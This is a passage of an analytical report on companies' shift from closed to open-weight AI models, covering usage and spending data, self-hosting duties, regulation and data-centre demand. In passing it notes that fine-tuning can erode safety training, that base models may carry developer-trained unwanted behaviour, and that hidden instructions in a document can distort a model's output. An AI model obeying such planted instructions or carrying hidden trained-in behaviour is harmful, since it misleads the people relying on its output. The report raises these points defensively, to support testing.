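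The US government has also treated a provider's continuing influence over its models as a security risk. Zafar reports that the Pentagon had flagged Anthropic as a supply-chain risk before the June order. That dispute began when the company sought assurances that the government wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. When Anthropic challenged the designation in court, the government argued that the company's ability to influence its models was a danger.

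The government's argument could apply to any hosted model, since the provider can change the model. Most businesses have less to fear from such changes than an army does. A company that holds the weights itself removes the risk of remote changes, but the model may still have unwanted behaviour that its original developer trained into it. This is one of the worries about Chinese base models.

### Getting similar control from a contract

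A company can obtain some of these protections without running its own model. A private cloud contract can reserve servers for one customer, keep its data in a chosen place, limit how long the provider stores it and require notice before the provider changes the model version. If confidentiality is the main concern, such a contract may be enough, and it avoids the staff costs of self-hosting.

Such a contract can't guarantee continued service. OpenAI's agreement lets it suspend access when the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency, without notice if necessary. Anthropic disabled its two models for every customer in June, so a private contract presumably offered no protection. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they should have internal controls to check the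 nationality of their AI users.

An open-weight model in a private cloud is safer in this respect. If the host withdraws its service, the company can load the same weights on another host's machines. For a specialised model, this works only if the company has its own copy of the fine-tuned weights and has tested them elsewhere. With those precautions, a company too small to keep its own GPUs busy can avoid depending on any one provider, though it would still depend on someone's data centre.

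### Duties that pass to the company

Once a company has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't withdraw them, but it also can't repair them. When a central provider learns of a new way around its safeguards, it can update them for all its customers at once. A company that runs its own model has to learn of the problem, fix it, test the result and install the new version. It also has to patch the serving software, control who can use the model and keep logs to detect misuse. Those logs may contain the confidential text that the company wanted to keep from a provider.

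Kulp reports that companies using open-weight models need to evaluate them rigorously, because their training data is unknown, and to take extra care over where they download them, because of the risk of malware. Companies also need to protect the weights of the models they train, because a model trained on private documents may reproduce parts of them, and a stolen copy could reveal confidential information.

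Companies that use OpenAI's services already carry some of these duties, because OpenAI makes customers solely responsible for judging whether answers are accurate and suitable. But OpenAI agrees to cover certain costs if someone claims that its services infringe intellectual property. That protection doesn't extend to a model the company trained from someone else's open weights, so the company would need protection from another supplier or have to bear the risk itself.

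Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, just as it can make the model forget other abilities. Anthropic says that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, though it has an interest in that argument. A company should therefore test how its model handles harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. Testing matters most for a model that the public can use or that can act through other software. A contract-reading model has fewer ways to do harm, but hidden instructions in a counterparty's document might still distort its output.

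The EU's AI Act treats a company that fine-tunes another developer's general-purpose model as the provider of the new version only if it has changed the model significantly. The Next Web reports that the European Commission's guidelines use about a third of the original training computation as an indicative threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Onit's model would have processed about 9 billion tokens even if it had read a 100,000-token contract, the longest in its data, for each of its 89,517 labels. If its base model had been trained on 10 trillion tokens, the threshold would be about 3.3 trillion, or 370 times as many. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, can apply no matter how little training a company has done.

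Most of the duties for the general-purpose model therefore stay with its original developer, which saves a company work but leaves it dependent on that developer's documentation. In The Next Web's example, a European law firm that adopts Tenet would rely on a chain of documentation beginning with Moonshot in Beijing.

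## What companies buy and what it means for infrastructure spending

A company that pays several times more for a closed frontier model when a cheaper open one is available presumably believes its work needs the expensive model. In 2025 most buyers acted as if they believed this. In 2026 many of them moved much of their use to open-weight models, but most spending still went to closed ones.

### An estimate of $24.8 billion in lost savings

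*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) studied purchases on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models from more than 60 providers. From May to September 2025, closed models accounted for an average of 79% of the tokens and 96% of the spending. Closed models cost about six times as much per token as open models, though open models scored about 90% as well on a test of PhD-level science. In the first half of 2025, open models took an average of 13 weeks to match the best closed model on that test, down from 27 weeks a year earlier.

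The researchers estimated the lost savings in three steps:

1. Find the closed models for which an open model was both cheaper and better on benchmarks.
2. Calculate what customers would have saved by switching to the open model.
3. Apply the percentage saved to the whole market for running models.

On OpenRouter, the saving for 2025 was $104 million to $146 million, or 57% to 80% of customers' spending there, depending on how the researchers matched the models. Their preferred estimate for the wider market is $24.8 billion, which applies a middle value of about 71% to a market size of $35.1 billion taken from survey data by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. The lowest percentage and smallest market estimate together give $20.1 billion, and the highest of both give $48.3 billion.

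The third step is the weakest, because OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market. Nagle and Yue argue that its customers are unusually willing to try open models, so other buyers probably waste even more money. But large companies often buy directly from a provider, and may have different work and prices. The spending figures also multiply tokens by standard prices, which ignores discounts for repeated text. Those discounts cut one developer's Claude bill sharply in Pegatron's test, and would make closed models cheaper than they look here. The study tests whether buyers need closed models, but it leaves out fine-tuned models, so it can't show whether buyers need general-purpose models.

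### Why buyers may have been right to pay more

Nagle accepts that some buyers have good reasons to stay with closed models. In *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, he tells Eastwood that companies build software around a model and refine it over time, so switching is costly at first. The $24.8 billion doesn't include those costs. Buyers may also find it easier to settle questions of reliability, security and regulation with a closed provider, especially if the open alternative comes from China. Nagle thinks other reasons are mistaken, such as the fear that using an open model makes a company's data public. But even a 10% gap in test scores can justify a higher price on long tasks where errors compound or where staff time costs far more than tokens.

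Surveys of larger companies in 2025 found even less interest in open models. Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic, reported mid-year that open models handled 13% of its respondents' AI workloads, down from 19% six months earlier. Another investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), surveyed 100 chief information officers, many of whom saw less need for fine-tuning as general models improved and found it harder to switch models once they had built agents around one. These answers are evidence against specialised models as well as open ones, although they reflect managers' beliefs, not measured performance. Both firms have invested in OpenRouter, which profits when customers use many models.

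### The change in 2026

By 2026 companies were paying closer attention to their AI bills. Databricks, which sells data and AI software to large companies, sets a budget for each user when it gives new frontier models to its 12,000 employees. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, cites a 281-fold gap in spending between the median business user of AI and a user at the 99th percentile. A company can therefore cut its bill substantially by limiting its few heaviest users' spending or moving their work to a cheaper model.

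The best open models had also become more competitive. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that in September the strongest open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a widely used benchmark index and cost 60% as much.

Open models' share of usage then rose quickly on every platform that publishes figures. Vercel runs a service like OpenRouter's for companies' software, and Databricks runs one for large enterprises.

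| Platform | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | May–September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| OpenRouter | Late 2025 | About a third | – |
| OpenRouter, named models only | Early June 2026 | 69% | – |
| Vercel | April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
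| Databricks | July 2026 | 7.3% | – |
| Databricks | November 2026 | 30.9% | – |

The late-2025 figure comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and a16z. The 69% comes from the investor Tunguz, who cautions that open models still handle only a fraction of AI use overall. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports Vercel's August shares, and heise online (2026) reported in October that the token share there had passed 70%.

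Open models' share of tokens varies widely between platforms, even in the same month. In June, it was 69% on OpenRouter and 29% on Vercel. In July, it was 36% on Vercel and 7.3% on Databricks, whose customers are the most similar to the large companies in Menlo's survey. The Databricks chart comparing open and closed models counts only models that Databricks hosts itself, so it misses companies that buy directly from a developer. All three platforms show a rapid rise for open models, but none gives a figure for the whole market.

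DeepSeek dominates OpenRouter's current rankings. In the week to 7 December, two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 91 trillion of the 147 trillion tokens that went to the ten most-used models, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. The only closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic in the top ten, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, processed 17 trillion between them. These figures could change substantially if a few large customers switched models, and DeepSeek's leading version lost 28% of its volume in that week alone.

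The average price per token also fell, mainly because customers chose cheaper models. Vercel calculates in *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) that July's average price would have been almost flat if customers had kept June's mix of models. This fits Zhu's finding that list prices, adjusted for capability, didn't fall in the first half of the year. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports that the average price fell another 23.2% in August. Developers have since lowered their prices too, as Anthropic did with Claude Haiku 5.5.

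Switching models seems easy for these customers. A Vercel customer can do it by editing one line of code, and three-quarters of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their mix in July. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that by autumn most of the traffic ran on models less than two months old. Yet Anthropic took 65% of the spending in July, at 4.4 times the average price of other developers' tokens. Habit can't easily explain that when switching takes so little effort. When Claude Fable 5 returned after its suspension, its daily volume recovered to the old level, although nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. Many buyers evidently believe that some of their work is worth paying frontier prices for.

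### Why shares of tokens, spending and companies differ

A share of tokens becomes a much smaller share of spending when the tokens are cheap. If t is open models' share of tokens and a closed token costs k times as much as an open one, then

open share of spending = t ÷ (t + k × (1 − t))

Open models accounted for 56% of tokens and 14% of spending in Vercel's August data, which implies that closed models' tokens cost nearly eight times as much. At that ratio, open models would need about 89% of tokens to account for half the spending.

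Developers of closed models don't necessarily earn less when their share of spending falls. Total spending on Vercel grew by 37% in July, so spending on closed models grew by about 30% even as their share fell from over 96% to 91.4%. These amounts use list prices, though, and some of the growth came from new customers.

Spending share reflects commercial value better than token share does, but it measures what buyers pay, not what they gain. If a company gets the same work done with a model at an eighth of the price, that work is worth just as much to the company but adds far less to total spending. Spending data can therefore make the assumption that valuable AI needs the largest models look stronger than it is.

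Measuring adoption by the share of companies gives yet another result. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers used an open model in June, when open models processed 29% of all customers' tokens. A few heavy users can account for most of the tokens, but in a share of companies, one that runs a small trial counts as much as one that runs agents all day. Company shares also depend on what counts as use. Databricks counts every provider an active company has used since 20 July, so a company that tried a second provider once and gave it up still counts as using two.

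### Open models are often very large

A company that moves from a closed model to an open one hasn't necessarily moved to a smaller one. Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for more than 90% of the growth in open models' share of Vercel spending in July. Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Z.ai's, GLM-5.2, has 753 billion. They cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. OpenRouter's top ten includes a free NVIDIA model with 550 billion parameters.

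Aubakirova and colleagues found that small models' share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell during 2025, while the shares of medium and large models rose. They classed models with fewer than 15 billion parameters as small and those with 15 to 70 billion as medium. The researchers warn that companies often run small models on their own machines, where OpenRouter doesn't record their use, so total use of small models may have grown. More than half of the open-model tokens also went to role-play and storytelling, which have little to do with the business tasks in this report.

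Companies can also move to smaller models that are still closed. When OpenAI's volume on Vercel grew in July, 85% of the added tokens went to GPT-5 Nano, the cheapest model in its family. Customers who moved to the smaller model still bought from a central provider but no longer paid for a frontier model.

Customers of hosted services do use specialised models heavily. Lambert's *How big is the open model economy today?* (2026) reports that by early November Fireworks AI was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, or 280 trillion a week, through customers' customised models. That was over twice as many as in the summer. OpenRouter as a whole processed 210 trillion in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

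If the Fireworks figure is right, customers have moved far beyond trials of specialised models. But it comes from a company that sells the service, and Lambert calls all the available measures of open-model use very imprecise. The figure also doesn't show how large the customised models are, or how many customers account for most of the tokens. Because these models run on Fireworks' service, the figure is evidence against the need for general models but not against central hosting.

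### How many questions a local model can answer

Data centres would lose more work if companies and individuals ran models on their own computers. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Stanford and the hosting company Together AI, estimated how much of today's use could move to local models. The researchers gave more than 20 of these models about a million questions. Roughly half came from real ChatGPT conversations, and most of the others were reasoning problems. A language model judged the answers.

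The best single model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, successfully answered 71.3% of the questions, up from 23.2% for the best local model of 2023 and 48.7% for the best of 2024. When the researchers picked the best local model for each question, the share rose to 88.7%. That share was above 90% for creative subjects and 68% for technical fields such as architecture and engineering.

The 71.3% is the more realistic figure for a company. The higher one counts a question as answered if any of the models got it right, and nobody knows in advance which model that will be. Luck also raises the higher figure when there are many models. If ten models guessed independently and at random on a question with ten possible answers, at least one would be right 65% of the time. This may have affected the study's results, because on three of its four sets of questions the best-of-many score was higher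 for the local models than for the frontier models, of which there were far fewer.

"Local" also covers some fairly large models. The researchers included any model with up to 20 billion active parameters, such as gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion in total and needs far more memory than most office computers have. A model with eight billion parameters answered 57.5% of the questions. For the ChatGPT conversations, the judge compared answers with those of Qwen3-235B, an open model, so success there doesn't mean matching the best closed models.

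None of the tests involved agents or a conversation of more than one turn. This limits what the study can show about demand for data centres, because agents and coding tools use so many tokens. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half late in the year, and that programming requests routinely exceeded 20,000 input tokens. Local models might therefore be able to answer most questions but take over only a small part of the computing.

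### Energy use on local and data-centre chips

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also measured how efficiently different chips run the same model. They divided the model's accuracy by the average power it used, in watts, and separately by the energy it used per question, in joules. NVIDIA's B200, a data-centre GPU, achieved 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as Apple's M4 Max, a chip for personal computers. Because the B200 also finished sooner, it achieved 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule.

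A small local model doesn't always save energy over a larger hosted one. Dividing the study's accuracy scores by its accuracy per joule gives these approximate amounts of energy per question:

| Model | Apple M4 Max | NVIDIA B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 4.2 watt-hours | 1.8 watt-hours |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion parameters | 4.7 watt-hours | 2.9 watt-hours |

By these figures, the larger model in a data centre used less energy than the small one on a personal computer and answered more questions correctly. Gpt-oss is a mixture-of-experts model with only a few billion active parameters. Running the small model in the data centre saved the most energy, which supports using small models but not running them locally.

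The measurements may be off in either direction. The same kind of division implies that the Apple computer drew about 350 watts while running the eight-billion-parameter model and the B200 about 250. A personal computer is unlikely to use more power than a top data-centre GPU, so the study may make local chips look worse than they are. The figures also leave out the energy data centres use for cooling. But the researchers ran one question at a time on every chip, and a data centre normally processes many requests together, which would widen its lead.

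The study then simulated a day with 80.2 million questions, sending easy ones to small models on Apple computers and hard ones to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. Perfect sorting cut energy use by 80.4% compared with sending everything to the large model. Sorting that was right 80% of the time cut it by 64.3%, with no loss of accuracy. But the researchers assumed that every sorting mistake sent a question to the large model, so mistakes wasted energy but never produced a wrong answer. Real routers and checkers also make mistakes that lead to wrong answers, as the cascades in earlier tests did.

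### Two views of infrastructure spending

Nagle and Yue cite an estimate that companies would spend $520 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, about 15 times their $35.1 billion figure for the inference market. The comparison is loose, because data centres also train models and run subscription chatbots, but it does show that investors need demand to grow a lot. There are two opposing views on how cheap, specialised models will affect that growth.

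One view is that they will reduce it. The computing that a given job needs is roughly

number of tasks × tokens per task × operations per token

If companies moved 70% of their tokens to models that need a tenth of the operations, their computing needs would fall to 37% of what they were (30% for the work that stays and 7% for the rest). Data centres planned for everyone to keep using frontier models would then have far too much capacity.

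The other view is that lower prices will lead companies to use much more AI, as more efficient steam engines once led Britain to burn more coal. In the example, computing returns to its old level once total use grows 2.7-fold. Use of some services has recently grown by much more than that. a16z's *State of AI* (2025) reports that OpenRouter processed just over a trillion tokens a day in late 2025. By November 2026 it was processing 30 trillion. Tasks are also getting longer. The average prompt on OpenRouter grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000 in under two years, and requests to Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens as requests to K2.5.

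Much of this growth would have happened without lower prices. On Vercel, volume rose by about 26% in June, when the average price was flat, and by 59% in July, when it fell 13.6%. The faster growth in July fits the second view, but it could also be explained by the new models for agents released that month, or by customers moving to both services from elsewhere. The revenue evidence is also unclear. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's volume nearly tripled after March while its revenue per token fell by about 60%, which would have raised revenue by only a fifth. These estimates are inconsistent with the 29% monthly growth in the title, which would have nearly tripled revenue in four months.

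GPU rents give some support to the second view. The reported rent of a B200 rose sharply between the summer and late November, while open models' share of tokens was climbing on Vercel and Databricks. If cheaper models had already cut demand for hardware, rents should have fallen. But rents also depend on how many chips NVIDIA can supply and how many GPUs developers need for training, so the increase may have little to do with running models.

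The effect also depends on the type of investment. Customers who move from Claude to a hosted open model reduce Anthropic's revenue but still use a data centre. Companies that run their own servers may need more chips in total, because those servers are often idle, so a move away from central providers could reduce the providers' revenue and increase chip makers' sales. Training specialised models also uses GPUs. The biggest threat to the owner of a new data centre is small models that run on computers people already own, and nobody measures that use well.

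### What would tell the two views apart

The most useful evidence would come from following the same companies before and after they switch to cheaper models. If a company's cost per task falls by 80%, it must run five times as many tasks to spend as much as before. Vercel publishes the change in its teams' cost per token (the median fell 2.9% in July) but not the change in their total bills or computing needs. Its total growth figures combine existing and new customers.

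Researchers would also need to know which models the hardware is running. Hosting companies could publish how many GPU-hours they use for small and large models, and how many go to training. Without those numbers, rents for different chips are a rough guide. Older GPUs such as the H100 can run small models well, while the largest models need the newest chips with the most memory. If small models were replacing large ones without much growth in total use, rents for the newest chips should fall first as new supply arrived. If rents for both held up, that would suggest cheaper models were adding to demand.

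Finally, someone would have to survey companies about the models they run on their own machines. OpenRouter, Vercel and Databricks can count only the requests that pass through them. If a company replaced a million API calls with a small model on its own server, that usage would disappear from their figures.
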